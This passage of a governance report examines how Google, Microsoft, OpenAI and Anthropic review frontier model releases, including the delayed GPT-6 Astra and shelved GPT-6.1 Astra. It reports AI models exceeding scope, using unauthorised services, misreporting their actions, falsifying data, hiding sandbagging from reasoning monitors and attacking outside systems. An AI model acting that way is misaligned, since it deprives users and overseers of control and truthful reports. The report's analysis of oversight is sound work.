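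According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early ethics and safety assessments during development and gives the developers feedback. After training, a group outside the development team runs "assurance evaluations", using test data that it keeps from the developers. The council reviews the results and "informs release decisions". That wording makes it an adviser, much like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

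Keeping the testers and their data separate from the developers is a strength, because developers who know the test questions can unintentionally train a model to pass them. The reviewers would then see good scores that mean very little. OpenAI's framework does not require this separation.

The fourth body, the AGI Futures Council, consists of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It advises the board and management on the long-term benefits and risks of AGI. This gives some directors a regular reason to discuss safety, but Google does not describe the council as having power over individual launches.

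It is therefore likely that the Responsibility and Safety Council usually advises and the Launch Review forum then decides. It is unclear whether the forum can approve a model against the council's advice, or whether the same people sit on both.

### "The appropriate governance function"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the conditions for releasing a dangerous model. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest on the company's website in July. The framework uses two kinds of capability threshold. Critical Capability Levels mark where a model could contribute to severe harm, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels are meant to cover significant but less severe harm.

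If a new model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, staff would develop safeguards, test how robust they are, assess the remaining risk, and write a safety case. Google could then release the model outside the company only after "the appropriate governance function" found the risk acceptable.

On paper, the governance function has the power to decide, since a launch cannot go ahead without its approval. OpenAI's framework is weaker here because it lets the chief executive go ahead without his advisers. But Google's framework does not say who the governance function is. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate, although the framework never mentions it. The word "appropriate" suggests that different people may decide in different cases, and for a small release the function could conceivably be one manager.

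Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph section on governance, in which Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and that legal, compliance and safety reviews have escalation procedures. A member of GovAI, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, thought the new version was an improvement overall but found this section thin. It does not explain who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree. The *Progress Report* partly covers the first point but not the other two.

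The governance function also has a good deal of latitude, and some decisions never reach it:

- If staff conclude that a model is below every threshold, the framework treats its risk as acceptable without a further determination. The people who interpret the tests therefore decide whether this review happens at all, though the Launch Review forum presumably still looks at the model.
- For a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, the governance function can allow Google to skip the full capability assessment.
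- When judging the remaining risk, Google may take account of other companies' models. If an equally capable model is already public with weak safeguards, Google's model is likely to add less risk. Google's framework lacks the conditions that OpenAI attaches to its similar allowance, such as admitting the change publicly.
- A model that reaches only a misuse threshold, such as the one for cyberattacks, needs no such approval before Google's own employees use it. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders.

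The last exemption is reasonable if the danger is a malicious employee. But it would leave other companies poorly protected from a model that attacks their systems by itself during testing, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. Google partly addresses that danger with its thresholds for automated AI research and for models that can evade oversight. Once a model reaches one of these thresholds, the governance function must also approve "high-risk" internal uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure.

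Google says that its assessments "often involve some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Most risk decisions involve a similar balance, but the room for judgment makes it more important who decides. A safety researcher and a product executive could reach different conclusions from the same results, and both could claim to have followed the framework.

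### Gemini 2.5 Pro: the release came before the documents

The best-known dispute about a Google release concerns the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Google made the model available to everyone for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card (its equivalent of a system card) because it considered the model an "experimental" release.

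Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch. One AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". A critic quoted in the same article feared that Google would then stop releasing separate results for fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on. Google published the longer report in late June, about three months after the public began using the model.

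In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter about this, published by PauseAI. Google had joined other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, promising to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations took part in testing. The lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the card lacked detail about outside tests and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, had been involved.

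Google DeepMind told Fortune and TIME that it was keeping its public commitments. A spokesperson said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the British institute and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The company had now answered, several months late, the question of who had tested the model. But it did not give the dates of the tests, so outsiders still could not tell whether they had finished before 25 March.

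The dates matter for judging the review. Google may have completed every test, shown the results to the Responsibility and Safety Council and obtained approval in the usual way, then been slow to publish. Or the "experimental" label may have allowed Google to release the model before the reviewers had finished. The technical report favours the first explanation because it places assurance tests before the release decision, but it describes the process only in general terms. The late card is good evidence that Google thought public reporting could wait, but weak evidence about how closely anyone examined the model.

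The lawmakers' most useful request was that Google define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google has since partly done this. Version 3.1 of its framework defines an "external deployment" as any release to people outside Google, and counts only small, private releases to particular groups as low-risk. A free model open to everyone would not qualify, so Google would now have to assess its dangerous capabilities before launch, even if it called the model experimental. The framework still sets no deadline for publishing the results.

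That spring, safety researchers also criticised Meta's model card for Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's, according to Nolan. Again, a short card could follow either a long internal review or a hurried one.

### Gemini 4 Argon: 217 pages

By October 2026 Google was publishing far more. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on Google's newest frontier model, has separate sections on independent outside testing for three kinds of misuse: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. It also assesses whether Google could lose control of the model and how much AI has sped up the company's own research. One heading reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development.

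The report runs to 217 pages and the model card to another 14, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi's commentary on both. Google wrote that it had expanded its reporting because frontier models are advancing quickly and managing the risks responsibly requires "greater transparency and accountability to the public".

Google reported that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching three thresholds: the Critical levels for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons, and the Tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", which concerns a model's ability to get around human oversight. Google added new safeguards in response.

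The word "approaching" leaves unclear which review Argon needed. Under the framework, a model that might soon reach a Critical level triggers a response plan, while one that has reached it also needs a safety case, a full written argument that the governance function must review before an external launch. If Google treated Argon as having reached the two Critical levels, its reviewers had to judge a safety case for each; otherwise, they could have approved the launch without them.

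The model card states that the results of red-teaming "satisfied required launch thresholds". Zvi did not find this reassuring. A reader would need to know who set the thresholds, whether they did so before seeing the results, and how close the model came to failing. He was also frustrated that he could not work out what some scores elsewhere in the safety report meant, and he noticed that Google sometimes changed which older model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always came out ahead. Selective comparisons are common in marketing but would be a serious fault in papers meant for the people approving a launch. It is not publicly known whether those people saw the same comparisons.

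More broadly, Zvi discusses the growing use of "holistic" assessments, in which a developer runs many tests and then makes an overall judgement. He argues that this works if the company has a strong safety culture, and "utterly fails" if the people in charge only want to appear careful. He thought the three leading laboratories' practical decisions had seemed reasonable so far. Google's arrangements raise the same difficulty, because an outsider can now read a great deal of the evidence but still has to trust the company's final judgement.

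### How Microsoft decides

Microsoft sells access to other companies' models and has a separate policy for the models it develops. That policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), has the same title as OpenAI's newer policy. Microsoft's framework tracks five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

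Microsoft staff first test a model on "leading indicators", which are benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. They run these several times during training and again before deployment. If the model has frontier abilities, staff then assess it more deeply, trying to draw out everything it can do, and rate it low, medium, high or critical for each danger. Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary rules, but a high or critical rating requires further review and stronger safeguards.

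The papers then go to the "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, or to their delegates, with a recommendation to deploy. The recommendation must argue three things:

1. Safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium.
2. The model's marginal benefits outweigh any risk that remains.
3. The safeguards and documentation will allow Microsoft to deploy it securely.

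The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff prepared the recommendation in "a good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model" and reduce its risks. This is an unusually direct instruction to question the evidence, because an executive who follows it has to ask how hard the testers tried as well as look at the scores. But testers can make an honest effort and still miss something, and a busy delegate could satisfy the rule by asking them whether they had done their best.

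Microsoft does not specify who writes the recommendation, which executives qualify as the responsible officers, or how far down the company they may delegate the decision. Internal auditors and the board oversee the framework as part of Microsoft's normal corporate governance, and employees can report concerns anonymously. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them, but the framework does not give that officer a specific role in release decisions.

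Microsoft goes further than Google on one point. If it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause both development and deployment until its methods improve. Anthropic dropped a broadly similar pledge in February 2026, the month Microsoft published this version. As at the other companies, the value of the promise depends on who decides that a risk can't be sufficiently reduced, and at Microsoft that would presumably be the same executives.

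The evidence that these executives receive has two weaknesses. The first is the final test, in which staff rate the model again after adding safeguards to confirm that its capabilities are now low or medium. This is much the same method that OpenAI abandoned in 2025, and it has the same weakness against patient attackers. Microsoft also plans other protections, such as monitoring for abuse and releasing models in phases, but an executive who saw only the second rating could easily be misled.

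The other weakness is that Microsoft has no written thresholds for two of the five dangers, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is still researching how to test models for them and what level of risk to accept. Microsoft is honest about this, and the science is immature, but its executives must decide case by case about the danger that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident made most prominent.

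The framework also applies mainly to Microsoft's own models. It covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power used for the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft adapted lightly for a product would normally fall below that threshold. Microsoft's broader AI governance rules would still apply to it, and the joint Deployment Safety Board, which the framework does not mention, might also review it. The 2022 test of GPT-4 in India involved this kind of model, so the new framework might not prevent a repeat.

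Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) has a chapter on how the company reviews decisions to make AI technologies available. The Microsoft web page on the report describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that verifies that staff have addressed the risks. As the India test showed, what a product team does can differ from the process the company describes.

### Comparing the two

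| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Responsibility and Safety Council | Staff, whom the framework does not identify, write a recommendation |
| Who decides | Launch Review forum; "the appropriate governance function" in the framework | Executive Officers for AI governance, or their delegates |
| Who oversees | Escalation procedures, without details | Internal audit and the board |
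| People named | Heads of the two advisory councils | None; job titles only |
| If the remaining risk is too high | No external release | Pause in development and deployment |

Microsoft explains more clearly than Google how a recommendation leads to a decision, and does so in a single document, while Google's explanation is spread across several. Google names more people, but they lead advisory bodies. Neither framework names a person who would be accountable for a bad approval, so both companies disclose less on this point than OpenAI, whose chief executive is responsible unless he designates someone else.

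These differences don't reliably show which company reviews its models better. Google's unnamed forum may be stricter than any committee with a published membership, and Microsoft's executives may read every test result or only the recommendation. The 217 pages on Argon give outside experts much more to check than Google offered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is an improvement regardless of what happened in the approval meeting. But most of what they can check is the testers' work. To judge the reviewers, they would need to know what the forum asked about that work and whether Google changed anything as a result.

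## Has a review ever stopped or delayed a release?

In November 2025 Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. By the end of the Musk trial in May 2026, he had testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 and shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, but the public record doesn't clearly show that a committee made either decision.

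### What Kolter would not say

O'Brien interviewed Kolter for the Associated Press in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), just after California and Delaware had made Kolter's oversight part of their agreements with OpenAI. Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

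Kolter's refusal to answer is not evidence either way about whether the committee has stopped a release, because he has to decline in both cases to keep its proceedings confidential. If he had answered "no" for as long as that was true, then the first time he declined to answer, everyone would have known that the committee had stopped something.

Confidentiality may make staff more willing to bring doubts to directors, and a company may show a committee an unfinished model sooner if a bad result will stay private. But it also means outsiders can't tell an active committee from an inactive one. Launch dates don't help, because developers seldom announce them in advance, and a two-week delay to an unannounced launch leaves no public trace.

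Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that the new commitments "could be a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be "words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which. Although OpenAI had served him with a subpoena at his home during the Musk litigation, he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if Kolter's group could hire staff.

Kolter's later testimony is much better evidence than his silence, because he gave it under oath and would know. It also concerns earlier models, since the trial ended almost three months before OpenAI raised its concerns about Astra. But the reported testimony doesn't include which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI had to fix. It is also unclear whether OpenAI could have refused. California's agreement lets the SSC require a halt, but both times Kolter spoke of requesting a delay. In practice, a request from a committee with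 that power may work as well as an order, in which case the committee would rarely need to give one.

### GPT-6 Astra: the August slowdown

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in a post, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), citing internal tests from "the past few days" and expert judgement. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, such as isolated test environments, limits on network access, and encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

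OpenAI acted quickly and before it was certain, which is how a precautionary policy should work. But the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It could argue that it specified the safeguards in the same announcement, so it only needed to pause the work that fell short of them. Somebody had to decide that this was enough, but the post attributes the conclusion to "us" and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the SSC or Sam Altman.

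The government does not seem to have ordered the slowdown. A White House official said that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The administration was still working out how it would evaluate models before release, so there was no federal approval process for Astra to go through. Companies that had seen the administration's draft did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

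Some of the slowdown had begun earlier, for a different reason. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to better isolate and monitor its training systems. It held back some larger runs, intended for future versions of Astra, for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the attack. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

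These pauses mostly concerned training, and a security failure prompted them, so they are weak evidence that anyone reviewing a launch had refused to approve it. The SSC oversees both the development and release of OpenAI's models, so the review that followed the attack was within its remit. But OpenAI's August and September posts about the pauses do not mention the committee, and it is unclear whether the directors asked for any of the changes or were only told about them.

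### The Critical finding

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, after earlier saying only that it could not rule this out. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. One way for a model to reach the Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.

The simplest evidence, Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, was also the least reliable. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, and OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better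 on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Experts at OpenAI then set Astra to attack well-protected software in a laboratory. They could supervise it for safety but not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

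This is impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, the outside security laboratory, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests. A reviewer who wanted to launch quickly could have reasonably argued that Astra was only High. OpenAI chose the rating that required more protection, which suggests that its assessment was more than a formality. OpenAI also had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because a lower rating would have been hard to defend a few weeks after its agents had broken into another company.

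### The conditions of release, and who accepted them

OpenAI wrote that it had delayed "parts of Astra's development and release" while it improved and tested its protections. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing its concerns. It had not published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay lasted.

The main condition was that most customers would not get Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack, compared with 92% for the Daybreak Blue version. OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and can stop a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions.

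Both measures had drawbacks for customers. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the restrictions would also hinder agencies and businesses trying to find weaknesses in their own systems. A company treating its review as a formality would probably have chosen conditions that restricted customers less.

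The system card describes a role for the SAG in the launch, but not in the August slowdown. According to the card, the internal Safeguards Report informed the group's "recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. This wording separates the advice from the decision, which the card for GPT-5.3-Codex did not do. But OpenAI used the same sentence, with only the product names changed, for two smaller models released on 22 September and for an agent product released a week later, so it reads like standard wording. The sentence does not mention the SSC or show whether the SAG had asked for the restrictions on cyber use.

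OpenAI also didn't specifically credit the SAG with the finding that Astra was Critical, writing only that "we determined" it. For the two smaller models, it wrote that the SAG had enough evidence to recommend that they were below Critical. The group may well have made both recommendations, but the public record mentions it only for the below-Critical one.

Outside organisations tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI summarised their results in the system card:

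| Tester | Main result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving attacks on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |
| UK AI Security Institute | In simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out | Limited time; some monitoring tests left unfinished |
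| Apollo Research | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol | Three days of testing; Astra often recognised that it was in a test |
| Four private red-teaming firms | No jailbreak serious enough to meet the criteria | OpenAI's own policies and tests determined what counted |

The launch also required somebody to accept that Astra would be harder to supervise than earlier models. OpenAI detects misbehaviour partly by reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6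 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not be able to catch this kind of deception reliably.

OpenAI said it was confident in releasing Astra anyway because the model respected restrictions more consistently than its predecessor. That is a sensible reason if the tests of Astra's behaviour are sound. But Apollo thought the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often noticed it was being tested and the testers had so little time. OpenAI partly addressed the first problem in a simulation of its employees' coding work. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious warnings than GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned being tested. However, this only removes cases in which a model writes down its suspicion, and Astra tends to write down less of its reasoning.

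A careful reviewer could have approved the launch on this evidence, particularly with the restrictions on cyber use, or asked for a few more weeks so that the British testers could finish. The public record does not show whether anyone in the SAG argued for a delay. On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable elsewhere. The reviewers may have known this before OpenAI told customers.

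### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had chosen not to, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is a clearer case than GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had set a target month and then dropped it.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision by telling The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in reporting its work to users. In some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions, and overall it was more deceptive than the previous model.

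"Scope" here means the limits of what the user has asked for or allowed. If an agent fixing a program lacks access to a file, it can stop and ask or look for a way around the restriction. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking and used outside tools or services even where that could be unsafe. If it then gave a misleading account of what it had done, the user would be unlikely to notice.

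The same article reports that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. Jain described a trade-off, because training an agent to push through obstacles can also teach it to push through those that somebody put there on purpose. Many users would have liked a more persistent agent, but not one that did things they had not authorised.

After an April 2025 update made its model flatter users, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception could block a launch even when users liked the model. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with that promise, whether or not the promise influenced the decision.

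It is much harder to tell what the standard was, because Jain's reported explanation contains no scores. On 29 September, the day after the announcement, OpenAI launched "dots", continuously running agents powered by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave a dot a series of related jobs and changed its permissions along the way without the user pointing this out. Testers found moderate breaches of scope in 8.6% of samples with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of those with ten. They found no severe breaches, and OpenAI judged the product safe enough to launch.

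OpenAI's decisions to release GPT-6 Astra and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could easily be consistent. GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded its limits far more often, or in more dangerous ways, and its dishonesty was a separate problem. But outsiders can't check this without comparable scores. Publishing both models' results side by side would show what OpenAI will refuse to release, which is more informative than another list of tests that a released model has passed.

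According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will look for the cause of the problems, use further training to reward the right behaviour, and build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. So the decision stopped one version, and somebody will eventually have to decide whether a repaired version is good enough to release.

### Anthropic's safer version of Mythos

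A developer can also hold back part of a model's abilities. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Axios at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release. Dario Amodei later cited a delay to Mythos as one of the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety.

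Under Anthropic's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have had to approve the release. It is unclear from Penn's remark whether the officer demanded the changes or approved a cautious plan the product team had already drawn up. The latter would not reflect badly on the officer, because product teams that expect a refusal often change their plans before asking.

### Who, or what, stopped these launches?

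OpenAI's decisions show that a leading developer will sometimes delay or cancel a launch it wants. They are weaker evidence about its review bodies, because several other explanations fit the facts.

The most likely explanation is that management decided on the advice of safety staff. OpenAI's framework gives the decision to Altman or someone he designates, and Jain, who explained the GPT-6.1 decision, is an executive responsible for safety. The problem may never have reached a committee. If Jain's staff saw the test results and the company's leaders agreed to withdraw the model, the SAG would have had nothing to recommend. That would be a good outcome, but it would be little evidence of what the SAG does when the leaders want to release a model.

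The SAG could also have been involved, because OpenAI's plans for protecting against a model at Astra's level cover harmful cyber actions that no user requested. A successor that ignored its limits might therefore have failed the SAG's safeguards review. The SSC had the authority too. Kolter told O'Brien that its work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would include an agent that misleads its users. Either body may have insisted on the decision in private, but Kolter's testimony is the only public evidence here that a committee pressed for a delay, and it concerns earlier models.

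Governments may have influenced OpenAI without ordering it to do anything. Engadget reported that by late September, OpenAI's agents had targeted the websites of two US government agencies and broken into Australia's public health insurance system, and that Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. Releasing an agent known to exceed its limits would have strengthened his case. OpenAI had also paused training, evaluation and other work involving tools for its most capable models after an agent got past its network restrictions, which might have made an October launch difficult in any case.

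Commercial motives are harder to separate from safety than critics sometimes suggest, because GPT-6.1 Astra's safety faults also made it a worse product. Businesses do not want an agent that uses services they have not approved and then misreports what it did. A more cynical theory is that OpenAI cancelled the launch to make its technology seem powerful. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, found this unconvincing because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, some users were promising to switch to Anthropic, and the announcement came the day before OpenAI's developer conference.

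OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing, for each launch it delays or cancels, two sentences on what the SAG recommended and whether the chief executive or the SSC made the final decision. That would give attackers nothing useful, and it would let a committee take credit for a refusal.

### Should the company decide alone?

Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra but argued that no private company should make this decision. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its own models, and had apparently waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed medical data. Even if OpenAI continues to behave well, a competitor may see its delay as an opportunity. Jackson thought that companies trailing the leaders, such as Google, Meta and xAI, had especially strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up. He wanted governments to assess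 models and decide whether they were safe enough to release.

One reply is that OpenAI's process worked. Its own staff designed the tests, found the problem and explained it to the public, and the company cancelled a planned launch. The staff also knew the model far better than any official would have. A government reviewer might have taken months to learn as much, and might have been less willing to cancel a popular product because of a few worrying test results.

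This is good evidence that internal review is not always for show. It does little to answer Jackson's objection that nobody can make a company reach the same decision next time. It is also hard to judge from one success how often the process fails, because when a company misses a fault, the public hears about it only after somebody else finds it.

On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model already in use. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had, according to Jackson. OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1 Astra partly for exceeding its limits. OpenAI had included some of the institute's results in GPT-6 Astra's system card, so it released the model despite knowing about this behaviour, or at least did not withdraw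 it. The institute could report its findings but had no power to delay the launch.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. The attacks took place in simulations, Astra often suspected that they were simulated, and in OpenAI's own tests it stayed within its limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The institute acknowledged that it did not know how far these suspicions had affected Astra's behaviour, and was running further experiments. A regulator with the power to refuse the launch would have faced the same ambiguous results. It would probably have judged them more fairly because it had no product to sell, but it would also have needed more time than the British testers had.

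## Who outside the review can check that it was done properly?

As far as the public knows, no outsider attends a release review or routinely reads its minutes. Outsiders have to rely on employees who speak up, researchers the companies let in, and governments that can demand documents. In October 2026 OpenAI lost four employees who knew its safety evidence well. David Robinson resigned, and the company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

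### What Robinson wrote when he resigned

In three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* in The Indian Express. He explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic, writing that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it rushed from one launch to the next.

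He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He also called for new science to make sure that more capable models choose safely "when we aren't looking", as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

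If a company expects to repair faults after a launch, its reviewers will probably let some known faults through. OpenAI did this when it decided that six complete jailbreaks need not block the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Reviewers at a nuclear plant would want to know whether the second and third safeguards would hold if the first failed, and would need time to find out.

None of the passages quoted in the press describes a particular review. In them, Robinson does not allege that anyone overruled the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), that a safety report was false, or that the group had too little time to read its papers. His complaint about sprints fits the compressed week of tests on GPT-4o, but he doesn't say in it which launches suffered. He may have felt bound by confidentiality. Or he may have thought that the reviews followed the rules but the rules were too lax, which would explain why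 he called for a different culture and better science rather than a different committee.

OpenAI replied that it will "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It has done both, most clearly with GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson's criticism also covers the launches that went ahead, and OpenAI did not say in its reply how carefully anyone reviewed those.

Robinson considered fighting for change from the inside but thought it next to impossible at the company's pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He could still usefully say how much of the SAG's reasoning OpenAI left out of the system cards he oversaw.

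### Three dismissals and a letter to the reviewers

The three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote directly to the people who review OpenAI's models. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is addressed to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Balesni worked on alignment tests and on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

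They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure which dealings with outside experts OpenAI still allowed. They asked the company to keep its promise to let independent assessors in, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

In the letter, the three also responded to several accusations. They all denied leaking to The Information, a news site, for an article about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang said the company had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

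On 9 October, OpenAI gave a different account, which Financial Express published in full. It said an internal investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to argue the details in public.

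Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, and the researchers say that one rumoured allegation, about a memo to the board, was never put to them. The letter does not claim that they lost their jobs for opposing a release, so it is not evidence that OpenAI punished a reviewer for refusing one. Companies also have good reasons to enforce confidentiality, since a leaked security flaw can do harm. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which suggests that many felt able to take a public position on the company's speed, at least before the dismissals.

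The SSC could resolve part of the dispute without publishing anyone's personnel file by reading the investigation and reporting whether the rules the researchers allegedly broke were clear at the time. The public record does not show whether the SSC or the SAG replied to the letter.

### Why reviewers need people who bring bad news

Reviewers mostly see evidence that other people have selected and summarised. Suppose a tester notices that a model's score is too low because it failed thirty hacking tasks only when a tool crashed. If she reports this in the Capabilities Report, the SAG can ask for the tests to be rerun. If she leaves it out because the launch is days away and colleagues have just lost their jobs, the SAG sees a reassuringly low score and has no reason to question it. The SSC is even further from the original evidence, because it depends largely on briefings from the company's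 leaders.

The dismissals could therefore weaken later reviews even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers. People who are unsure what a rule allows tend to be overly cautious, and an employee who might have told an assessor about a failed test may decide it is safer not to. OpenAI says it will be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but a written rule about what staff may tell outside assessors would probably reassure them more, because they could check it before speaking.

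### OpenAI's embedded assessors

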